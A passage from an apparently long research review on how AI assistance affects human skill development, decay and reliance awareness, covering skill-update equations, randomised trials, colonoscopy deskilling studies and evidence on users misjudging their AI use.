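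$$s_j \leftarrow s_j + \alpha_{\text{self}}\,(1-s_j)\,r_j,$$

and after an AI-assisted one,

$$s_j \leftarrow s_j + \alpha_{\text{AI}}\,(1-s_j)\,r_j.$$

The factor $1-s_j$ makes gains shrink as skill approaches its maximum. In the simulations, $\alpha_{\text{self}}$ is 0.05 and $\alpha_{\text{AI}}$ is 0.00105, so a user gains about 48 times as much skill from an unaided task as from an assisted one. Repeated reliance on AI also erodes skill, at a rate $\delta$ between 0.002 and 0.004 in the main experiments.

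For one skill, with $r = 1$ and a loss proportional to current skill (an added assumption), the expected change is

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + \underbrace{(1-D_t)\,\alpha_{\text{self}}(1-S_t)}_{\text{practice}} + \underbrace{D_t\,\alpha_{\text{AI}}(1-S_t)}_{\text{AI output}} - \underbrace{D_t\,\delta\,S_t}_{\text{disuse}}.$$

In this example, two analysts start with a skill of 0.70. One does every task herself, while the other does one in five and delegates the rest. The rates are invented, and are set at 0.10 for practice, 0.01 for learning from AI output and 0.02 for disuse to make the changes visible.

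| Step | Practises everything: skill | Practises one in five: gain from practice | Gain from AI output | Loss from disuse | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | | | | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.0060 | 0.0024 | 0.0112 | 0.697 |
| 2 | 0.757 | 0.0061 | 0.0024 | 0.0112 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.0061 | 0.0024 | 0.0111 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 0.803 | 0.0062 | 0.0025 | 0.0111 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.0062 | 0.0025 | 0.0110 | 0.687 |

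The second analyst's skill would eventually settle at 0.64. A beginner who delegated just as much but started below that level, at 0.30, would improve, reaching 0.37 after five steps. The same pattern of use therefore lowers one person's skill and raises another's, even though the rates are identical for both.

The results depend on those rates, which nobody measured. In a set of simulations by Di Santi and Florida, people who used AI for roughly 80% of tasks ended with an average skill of 0.33 when $\delta$ was 0.004, 0.54 when it was 0.002, and 1.00 when it was zero. Di Santi and Florida chose these values to test their metrics and state that they are not estimates of how fast real people lose skill. The 48-to-1 ratio is also an assumption, about how little people learn from AI output.

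### The logic-puzzle experiment

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to estimating such a rule from behaviour. Its 124 participants, all US residents with a degree, put six objects in order using five logical clues. They had two attempts at each puzzle, learned after the first how many objects were in the right place, and saw the solution at the end. Some objects also carried markings that hinted at their position, and participants could learn to use these hints.

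The first phase measured performance without AI for about eight minutes. In the second, which lasted 20 minutes, some participants could ask a simulated AI for help, and each request revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. The third phase repeated the first. Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved. The researchers randomly assigned 43 people to lose 0.1 points per request and 39 to lose 0.18, and gave the other 42 no AI. The AI was always right, so differences in its quality couldn't affect the results.

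People made 6.67 requests on average at the low price and 3.33 at the high one, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Judging from the count of people who never asked for help, 33 of the 82 with access made no requests, which would have diluted any effect of the price.

All three groups improved with practice. Between the first and third phases, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-price group and 1.32 in the low-price group. The difference between the no-AI and low-price groups was also not significant at the 5% level. The best randomised evidence here is that low-priced help left people slower but not less accurate. Final accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but the low-price group averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

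Wu and colleagues then estimated each person's ability with a model much like those in educational testing. Accuracy $A$ and the logarithm of response time $R$ are both noisy signs of a latent ability $\theta$, in phases 1 and 3:

$$A_i = \mu_A + \theta_i + \text{noise}, \qquad R_i = \mu_R - \theta_i + \text{noise}.$$

A person's final ability is their initial ability plus a change, $\theta_{i3} = \theta_{i1} + \Delta_i$, and the change depends on where they started and what they did while the AI was available:

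$$\Delta_i = a_0 + a_1\,\theta_{i1} + a_2\,\text{Solo}_i + \text{noise}.$$

*Solo share* is the fraction of time on each puzzle that a person spent before first asking for help, averaged over the puzzles in the second phase. Anyone who never asked has a solo share of 1. The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each person's ability and each coefficient.

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
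|---|---|---|
| Average change in ability | 0.668 | 0.485 to 0.851 |
| Initial ability | −0.531 | −0.756 to −0.307 |
| Solo share | 0.125 | 0.002 to 0.246 |
| Number of requests (in place of solo share) | 0.0004 | −0.122 to 0.124 |

People who thought for longer before asking improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement once the model included initial ability. A likely reason is that a count leaves out timing. Suppose two people each make three requests on a two-minute puzzle, but one first asks after five seconds and the other after 100. Their solo shares are 0.04 and 0.83, and only the second person has really tried to solve the puzzle before getting help. That person may also have a half-finished solution to compare with the help.

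In the three-term equation, practice depends on the share of tasks not delegated. If Wu and colleagues are right, an analyst who spends ten minutes on a forecast before asking the assistant has still practised, so counting the forecast as delegated would underestimate her skill.

The evidence for solo share is fairly weak, however. Its interval only just excludes zero, and includes zero once the model also accounts for the price of requests. The solo-share model best predicted the results of people left out of the fitting, but the models differed only modestly. The researchers also didn't randomise how long people waited. More determined people may both wait longer and learn more, and adjusting for initial ability doesn't remove that confound. Making the help button available only after a random delay would be a better test.

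The experiment shows how assisted performance can mislead an observer. When the researchers predicted final performance from second-phase performance, their predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for people who hadn't.

### How fast unused skills decay

The puzzle experiment took about an hour, so it could not measure the effects of disuse, which a much older literature covers. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles and found substantial loss when people stopped practising. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component, such as resuscitation, surgery and flying. Without use, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People had lost half their training gains in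 accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

These figures are averages over very different tasks. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that emergency airway skills decline within four to six months of training, but skill at inserting dialysis catheters doesn't decline until after a year. Parts of one skill can also fade at different speeds. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that beginners kept about 76% of their improvement in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their gain in rated quality.

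The shape of the decline is less certain than its existence. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the 2025 analysis, fitted a straight line. Curves fitted no better for speed. They fitted better for accuracy, but Tatel rejected them because they implied that skill sometimes rises with disuse. The line explains only 5% to 15% of the variation between results, depending on the measure. It also implies a loss of 0.14 to 0.58 standard deviations before any time has passed, which may mean that skill falls quickly in the first days and more slowly later.

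A model's long-run forecasts depend heavily on this choice. Suppose half of a gain disappears in 6.5 months. A linear decline leaves nothing after 13 months, but if a constant fraction disappears each month, as in the three-term equation, a quarter remains. Long studies could show which is right, but only 14 of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main data were longer than a year.

It's also a stretch to apply these rates to an analyst with an AI assistant. Her work is mostly mental, and the monthly rates come from physical tasks, although Arthur and colleagues included cognitive ones too. She is unlikely to stop practising completely. Tatel found that accuracy lasted better when people had occasional chances to perform, so the one task in five she still does herself may protect more of her skill than its share of her work suggests. Much of the research also follows newly trained people.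 *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found sparse data on experienced doctors and few studies designed to measure decay.

### Borrowed curves

Models of AI use often take the general finding that unused skills fade and attach it to a precise equation that the finding doesn't support. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, after some rescaling, skill changes at the rate

$$S(1-S)\,\big[(1-D)(1-S) - \Delta D S\big],$$

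where $\Delta$ sets the strength of decay. The factor $S(1-S)$ keeps skill between 0 and 1, and they describe it as "not an empirical claim about the exact form of human learning".

The choice of equation still has large effects. Under one equation, with full delegation, someone with a skill of 0.95 loses it less than a third as fast as someone at 0.67. If loss is instead proportional to skill, the person at 0.95 loses it 1.4 times as fast. Near-perfect experts are therefore relatively safe under the first equation and especially exposed under the second, and the retention studies don't settle which is right. Huang and Vishnoi report that their qualitative results hold under several other equations, which is reassuring about the mathematics but doesn't show that any of those equations describes people.

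Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, fit their model to data. Its practice term is $\alpha(S + 0.01)(1-S)(1-D)$ and its loss term is $\beta S D$. They estimated $\beta$ separately for education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation, getting values from 0.047 per session to 0.002 per month. But each estimate uses a single observed decline, which an equation with one adjustable rate can usually match whatever the equation's form. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves zero degrees of freedom.

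Another problem with the aviation figure is that a failure rate doesn't measure how much skill the pilots lost. Park and colleagues treat the 38% of pilots who failed certain simulator tasks as a 38% decline in average capability, reasoning that the pilots had once mastered those tasks. But if the pass mark is 0.80 and every pilot slips from 0.82 to 0.79, all of them fail after losing less than 4% of their skill.

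The practice term is harder to defend. In this model, people with skill near zero learn about 25 times more slowly than people at 0.5, and Park and colleagues conclude that lost capability is almost impossible to recover. Huang and Vishnoi's practice term also vanishes near zero. But in the puzzle experiment, people with lower initial ability improved more, which fits Di Santi and Florida's factor of $1-S$ better. The puzzle-solvers had degrees and weren't starting from zero, so this result doesn't rule out slow learning at very low skill. Still, the prediction that lost capability is almost impossible to recover needs better support than the formula alone.

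### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

After five steps, the two analysts in the worked example differ in skill by 0.136. Only 0.013 of that is skill the delegating analyst lost. The other 0.123 is skill she would have gained by practising, which the drift rate does not include.

Retention studies measure only loss, because they start with people who have already learned something. The puzzle experiment measures acquisition almost entirely, since nearly everyone's estimated ability rose. Some evidence presented as decay may concern acquisition too. Park and colleagues also fitted their equation to mathematics scores from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close, with three parameters for 102 data points. But the students tested in 2022 were different people from those tested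 in 2003. If technology contributed to the fall in scores, it did so mostly by reducing how much each new group learned, so a term for forgetting is the wrong explanation.

People who have lost a skill also differ from people who never had it. Tatel describes early experimenters who taught themselves typing or juggling, stopped for years, and then needed far less practice to regain their old level than to reach it the first time. This makes decay hard to measure, because a score averaged over ten attempts partly reflects relearning during the test. The analyst's answers to the first few questions of a probe task would be the best guide to how she'd cope if the assistant suddenly failed.

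Current skill, $S_t$, may not be enough to predict future skill. Suppose a veteran has slipped from 0.80 to 0.50 and a trainee has just climbed to 0.50. If they work the same way from now on, any of the equations above predicts the same future for both, yet the veteran will probably improve faster. Knowing their past improves the forecast, so the state is incomplete. One simple fix is to record each person's highest past skill, $M_t$, and add a relearning term $\rho\,(1-D_t)(M_t - S_t)$. With a practice rate of 0.10 and $\rho = 0.20$ (both invented), a step of full practice takes the trainee to 0.55 and the veteran to 0.61. The veteran might need only a short refresher course, while the trainee would still have most of the learning to do.

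## Evidence that AI assistance changes what people can do without it

The equations for skill all assume that working with an AI changes what a person can later do alone. Researchers test this by having some people work with AI and others do the same work without it, then testing everyone without AI. As before, lower scores in the group that used AI may mean only that they learned less, not that they lost any skill.

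### A mathematics trial and its reanalysis

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a guided tutor whose prompts were designed to protect learning, and a control group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

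During practice, students with the unrestricted chatbot earned grades 48% higher than the control group's, and students with the guided tutor earned grades 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the guided tutor largely avoided this loss. Bastani and colleagues conclude that, without safeguards, students used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

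Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2026 and found that the exam loss is less certain than it first appeared. Bastani and colleagues had assigned whole classrooms to the three groups, and their main analysis covers only 44 classrooms. Students in the same classroom share a teacher and lessons, so the 2,848 results carry much less information than 2,848 independent ones would. The usual correction for this can understate the uncertainty when the classrooms are few and unevenly divided. Six of the 13 classrooms with the unrestricted chatbot also had teachers who taught no classroom in another group, so they can't contribute to a comparison between classes with the same teacher.

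A more cautious method gives these results, on a scale where 1 is the maximum score:

| Compared with no AI | Effect on practice | Effect on exam | 95% interval for the exam effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | +0.137 | −0.054 | −0.124 to +0.015 |
| Guided tutor | +0.361 | −0.004 | −0.042 to +0.033 |

The published percentages imply that the control group averaged about 0.32 on the exam. On that basis, the best estimate for the unrestricted chatbot is still a 17% loss, but the interval runs from a 39% loss to a 5% gain. Without the adjustment for teachers, the estimate shrinks to a loss of about 6%.

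The contrast between practice and exam results still holds after the correction. Even at the favourable end of each interval, the exam gain is only about a tenth of the practice gain. Students got far more practice problems right with AI and learned little or nothing extra from doing so. This shows that assisted performance is a poor guide to skill, but not that AI reduced anyone's skill.

The exam also came minutes after practice, in the same session, and its problems matched the practice problems. It measured what students had just learned, and they might have remembered a different amount a month later.

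### Effects after ten minutes of use

Liu and colleagues tested much briefer use in three online trials, which recruited 1,222 people in the United States. Two were the fraction experiments from our earlier discussion of persistence. The third used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. In each trial, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

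| Trial | People analysed | Problems with AI available | Solved alone afterwards, AI group | Solved alone afterwards, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 12 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 11 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 168 | 5 | 76% | 89% |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the first is probably too large because of the exclusion rule mentioned earlier.

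In the reading trial, the AI group skipped 8% of the final questions and the control group skipped 1%, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. If people would have done as well on the questions they skipped as on those they attempted, skipping accounts for nearly half of the 13-point gap.

Less practice could explain much of the rest. In the fraction trials, participants saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, so people working alone could practise and learn from their mistakes. Those who copied the AI's answers did much less of both. But participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, and people who had just lost a tool that solved every problem may not have tried very hard on the last three. A test the next day would help distinguish reduced learning from a temporary lack of effort. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards, and they acknowledge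 that the effect may not last for hours or days.

In the second fraction trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. This difference alone does not show that asking for answers lowered their scores.

However, the 37 people who reported not using the AI solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. Both groups had worked alone, so using AI can't explain the gap. The people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions or more motivated, and a pretest of three easy problems didn't reveal the difference. Self-selection on that scale could also account for much of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. The 6-point difference between the randomly assigned groups is much better evidence.

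### Learning something new with AI

AI can affect how much people learn from a task that is new to them, even though they have no existing skill to lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned software developers to do a learning task with or without AI and then tested them without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the experiment had 52 developers and that those who had used AI scored 17% lower. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, but its size is uncertain because the sample was small. If the two groups were equally large, a 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.3.

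The developers with AI weren't significantly faster either, so they seem to have learned less without saving much time. Learning less may still be worthwhile when AI halves the time a task takes. The lowest scores came from those who delegated to the AI, though they may have delegated because they found the material hard.

Some evidence of the same problem comes from outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used logs from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform, and concluded that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. Four of its authors work for the company that owns the platform. Without random assignment, the study is also less able to rule out other changes in how students study. Barcaui (2025) provides better evidence that the effect can last. Liu and colleagues report that this randomised trial found lasting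 losses in performance among undergraduates who had done coursework with AI.

Other trials have found no loss, or a gain. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of experiments, describes two trials at a Chinese high school in which students received AI feedback on their physics homework for five weeks. On the end-of-term exam, which they took without AI, the groups that had received AI feedback scored 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than the groups that had not. None of these differences was statistically significant, and one comparison had only 83 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain in learning.

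Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI went on to write better ones unaided than people who had practised alone, even when tested a day later. The tool was not designed as a tutor. People who only saw an AI-written example, without a chance to edit it, did about as well as those who practised with AI, so most of the gain may have come from seeing the example.

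In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during chats. The suggestions helped less experienced agents most. When the software failed, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. An outage works like an unannounced probe task, so this is evidence that the agents had learned from the suggestions. But outages are rare, and the company didn't schedule them as an experiment.

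These results are compatible if people learn much more from AI output in some tasks than in others. The bare answer to a fraction problem gives almost no help with the next one, whereas someone who reads a good cover letter can see much of what makes it good. In the three-term equation for skill, the rate of learning from AI output would then be close to zero for fractions and could exceed the rate of learning from practice for cover letters. Di Santi and Florida's assumption that people learn 48 times as much from practice as from AI output can't be right for every task.

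### Learning the AI's mistakes

People can also learn the wrong thing from an AI. Vicente and colleagues (2025) gave 86 medical students a simulated diagnostic task whose right answer depended on the proportion of dark and light cells in an image. Some students received advice from an AI that was accurate on most cases but systematically wrong on one difficult kind, while a control group received no advice. Everyone then classified more images alone. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give the results.

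Students who had worked with the AI made errors 26% of the time on the kind of case it had got wrong, compared with 1% for the control group. On new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, they also chose the answer that matched the AI's bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the control group. On other cases, their error rate was about 0%, slightly better than the control group's 2%.

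A single shift in the students' cut-off could explain all of this. Suppose an image counts as "dark" when more than half its cells are dark, but the AI applies a cut-off of 35%. Students who pick up the AI's cut-off will misclassify images that are 40% dark and usually call evenly balanced ones dark. They will find images that are 60% dark easier, because these are now further from the cut-off. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make the same point in general terms and warn against treating the better accuracy and the bias as two separate changes in the person. The improvement of 2 percentage points is also small and uncertain.

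Even so, the example shows how an average can hide a bias. With these error rates, students who had absorbed the AI's bias would make fewer errors overall than the control group if difficult cases made up less than about 7% of the work. A model with one skill value would record this as an improvement. To capture the bias, the model would need separate values for different kinds of case, or a variable for the rule the person is using.

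Earlier work supports the bias result. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute reported three experiments in which people kept making an AI's errors when they no longer had its help. The participants could have done the task well without the AI, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why they relied on it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people acquire less of the bias when they are warned.

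The way an AI gives advice may also affect how well people do later without it. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) had 289 medical students do a simulated diagnosis task that included a criterion nobody had told them about. Some saw only the AI's advice, some also saw how confident the AI was, and some learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Later, working alone, the students who had received this feedback were right on 56% of the cases that depended on the hidden criterion, compared with 48% for those who had seen only the advice and 46% for those who had also seen the AI's confidence.

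This could mean that feedback helped students discover the criterion, or only that it made them readier to answer "positive", which was the correct answer in every one of those cases. The feedback group did worse than the other two groups on cases with known criteria (74% against 78% and 80%), and its overall accuracy was about the same as theirs. These results seem to show that the form of the advice changed how students later answered, but not that feedback made them better diagnosticians.

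### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies have much more established skill to lose than students or people recruited for online trials. Hospitals routinely measure that skill by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths, which they then switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

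The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when it is off. They point to an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

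The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the drop. Busy doctors may spend less time inspecting the colon, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on inspection time. Zhou also thinks that the patients before and after probably differed in ways the adjustment missed.

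The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period make explanations such as a change in patients or workload more plausible. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% when working without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so if patients and working conditions had stayed the same, detection with AI should have risen well above 28.4%. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI. A decline in the doctors' own ability could do the same, so the 25.3% figure can't show which explanation is right.

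Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the fall. The doctors did 795 colonoscopies without AI in the first period and 648 in the second. The second count excludes any that were among the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to lose a fifth of their detection rate because they practised slightly less for three months. If AI caused the fall, it probably made them look less carefully, which is closer to complacency than to a loss of skill.

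A later Norwegian study, which shares an author with the Polish one, found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

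| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after versus before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. For the inexperienced doctors, the apparent gain after AI disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did 25 or fewer in the last phase. Even if every doctor had kept their original rate, this change in who did the work would have raised the group's rate to about 36%. These doctors detected more with AI but, unlike the customer-support agents, didn't clearly keep the improvement. However, three of them did so few colonoscopies in the last phase that a modest lasting gain could have gone unnoticed.

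For the experienced doctors, the interval still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, lies just outside it. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough for their own performance to suffer.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the different results to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. This is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their AI systems, patients and measures of detection. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although doctors may improve for other reasons over three years.

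### Short-term effects, failure to learn and lasting loss

What a study can show about skill depends mainly on whether people could do the task before using AI and how long afterwards they took the unaided test.

| Study | Existing skill | Unaided test | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Basic fractions and reading | Immediately after AI | Short-term effect |
| Bastani and colleagues | Still learning | Minutes after AI | Failure to learn, over a very short period |
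| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers learning something new | After the learning task | Failure to learn |
| Lira and colleagues | Some writing skill | Up to a day later | Learning from AI output |
| Vicente and colleagues | Could do the task unaided | Phase after AI | Acquired bias |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Expert | Days without AI, during months of use | Possible decline while AI is in use |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Trainee and expert | After AI was removed | Gain or loss that outlasts use |

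The evidence is strongest for short-term effects. In three randomised trials, Liu and colleagues found that people performed worse without AI after using it. The evidence on failure to learn is more mixed, because some ways of using AI lead people to learn less than they would have alone, and others lead them to learn more. In Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, people who asked the AI for help did worse once it was removed, but they had chosen whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference.

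The evidence that people lastingly lose a skill they once had is by far the weakest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one, and that study measured doctors who were still using AI. A convincing study would need people who had been shown to have the skill, a similar group who kept working without AI, and a test well after the AI was gone. None of the studies in the table has all three.

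A study of whether people recover skills after they stop using AI would have to retest the comparison group too. In an experiment by Corbett and Tangen (2026), 375 people with false beliefs about psychology talked to an AI that corrected them, talked to one that didn't, or read a textbook passage. A reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that people who had talked to the correcting AI held the false belief 37 points less strongly, on a 100-point scale, than those who had talked to the neutral one, but only 21 points less strongly two months later. The gap narrowed mostly because the neutral group's false beliefs weakened by about 10 points, while the corrected group's strengthened by only 6. Similarly, a gap in skill could close after people stopped using AI because they recovered or because the comparison group got worse.

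These studies also provide little support for claims about whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that neither trials nor usage data yet show whether AI is eroding the formation of skills at scale.

The trials mostly provide evidence about two of the three terms in the analyst's equation, which are how much she learns from practice and how much she learns from AI output. They provide very little about the disuse term, so its rate still has to come from the older retention studies.

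## Whether users know how much they rely on AI

If the analyst's skill slips while she uses the assistant, she can only respond if she notices. The last variable in her state, *reliance awareness*, involves three beliefs, and she can be wrong about any of them. With invented numbers:

| What she estimates | Her estimate | The fact | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions she hands over | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
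| Share of her finished work that the assistant produced | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Share of questions she would get right alone | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.10 |

The first two can differ because she might hand over a question and then rewrite the answer, or write a report herself around an idea the assistant gave her. The error in the last row is her self-confidence minus her skill, $C_t - S_t$, both of which are already in her state.

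A model should keep the errors separate, with their signs, rather than combine them into one score. Subtracting their average size from 1 gives the analyst $A_t = 0.83$. A colleague with the opposite errors, who thinks he uses the assistant more than he does and underrates his own ability, would get the same score even though he would probably behave very differently.

### Bias and sensitivity

*Bias* is the average difference between an estimate and the truth. *Sensitivity* is how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose the analyst answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If she is 80% confident in every answer, she has no bias, but her confidence doesn't help her find the 20 mistakes. If she is 99% confident in each right answer and 95% in each wrong one, she is overconfident by about 18 percentage points, but her confidence perfectly separates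 the right answers from the wrong ones.

Researchers usually measure sensitivity by the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a right answer got a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. It is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Bias matters more for how much she delegates overall, while sensitivity matters more for which answers she checks.

### How often people use AI

Yu and colleagues tested whether people know how often they turn to a chatbot, in addition to their experiment on whether using one leads to more use. In the test, 498 people each did four short tasks, with a chatbot available for every task. A separate group read the tasks and chose whether to do them alone or with AI.

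| Tasks | Said they would use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 38% |
| Difficult | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

Even the difficult tasks took less than five minutes. The gap between how many people said they would use AI and how many did was widest on the easy tasks. For five tasks, about 2% of people said they would use it, while 21% to 54% did.

People overestimated how much time AI would save them when Yu and colleagues randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Across all tasks, they expected AI to save 56 seconds, and it saved about 8. They predicted their time without AI fairly accurately (99 seconds, against an actual 94), but they expected to need 43 seconds with AI and needed 86. Easy tasks took longer with AI (70 seconds, against 60 without it) because writing a prompt and reading the reply took longer than just answering.

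Someone who is tired may reasonably use AI for a small task even if it is slower, because it may take less effort. Averaged over easy and difficult tasks, people assigned to AI reported less mental effort than those working alone (1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale).

The comparison of predicted and actual use has two weaknesses. The predictions and the behaviour came from different samples, so the comparison shows that people underestimate AI use on average, but not which individuals are wrong or by how much. The question also asked how people would *prefer* to do each task, which isn't quite the same as asking what they would do. Someone may prefer to add 27 and 56 in their head and still use the chatbot when it is directly below the answer box.

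In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) compared self-assessment with behaviour in the same people. Fifty students solved 14 Python problems with advice from a chatbot that was set up to give wrong advice on six of them. Overreliance was the share of the wrong advice that a student followed. Afterwards, the students rated themselves on four statements, including one about accepting suggestions without understanding them.

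Self-assessment and overreliance correlated at 0.355, so self-assessment explained about 13% of the differences in overreliance. The students' trust in the chatbot after the task predicted overreliance about as well (0.441). With 50 students, a 95% interval for the first correlation runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.58. The true relationship may be stronger than the measured one because both measures are noisy, one based on six problems and the other on four survey items.

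A correlation also can't reveal bias. If every student believed they had followed half as much wrong advice as they had, the correlation would be perfect. To measure bias, Pitts and colleagues would have needed to ask students for an estimate in the same units as the behaviour, such as how many of the six pieces of wrong advice they thought they had followed.

### What the AI produced

People can also forget which parts of their work came from an AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for five ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then for a sentence about each idea. Participants came up with half the ideas and wrote half the sentences themselves, and a chatbot supplied the rest. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and reported where each idea and its wording had come from.

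| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correctly recalled the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Participant | AI | 64% |
| AI | AI | 79% |
| AI | Participant | 38% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the 38%. People who wrote up the chatbot's idea in their own words usually claimed the idea as theirs. They also credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence.

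These mistakes partly cancel out. If the four combinations are equally common, people with these error rates would attribute about 40% of the ideas to the AI, when the true figure is 50%. Someone could therefore have a roughly accurate sense of how much the AI contributed overall and still be unreliable about any particular idea. The participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

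The test may slightly exaggerate the problem because it showed people the sentence but not the original idea, which encourages them to judge the source of the idea by the source of the wording. But real documents go through many rounds of editing by both the person and the AI, which probably makes the sources harder to remember.

### How well people think they did, and would do alone

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. In the first experiment, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT on every problem. On average, they solved 13.0 and thought they had solved 16.5. People in an earlier study who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.5.

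Taken alone, this looks as if AI makes people overconfident. But the second experiment included a group without AI, and offered everyone money for an accurate estimate:

| Group | Solved | Thought they had solved | Overestimate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

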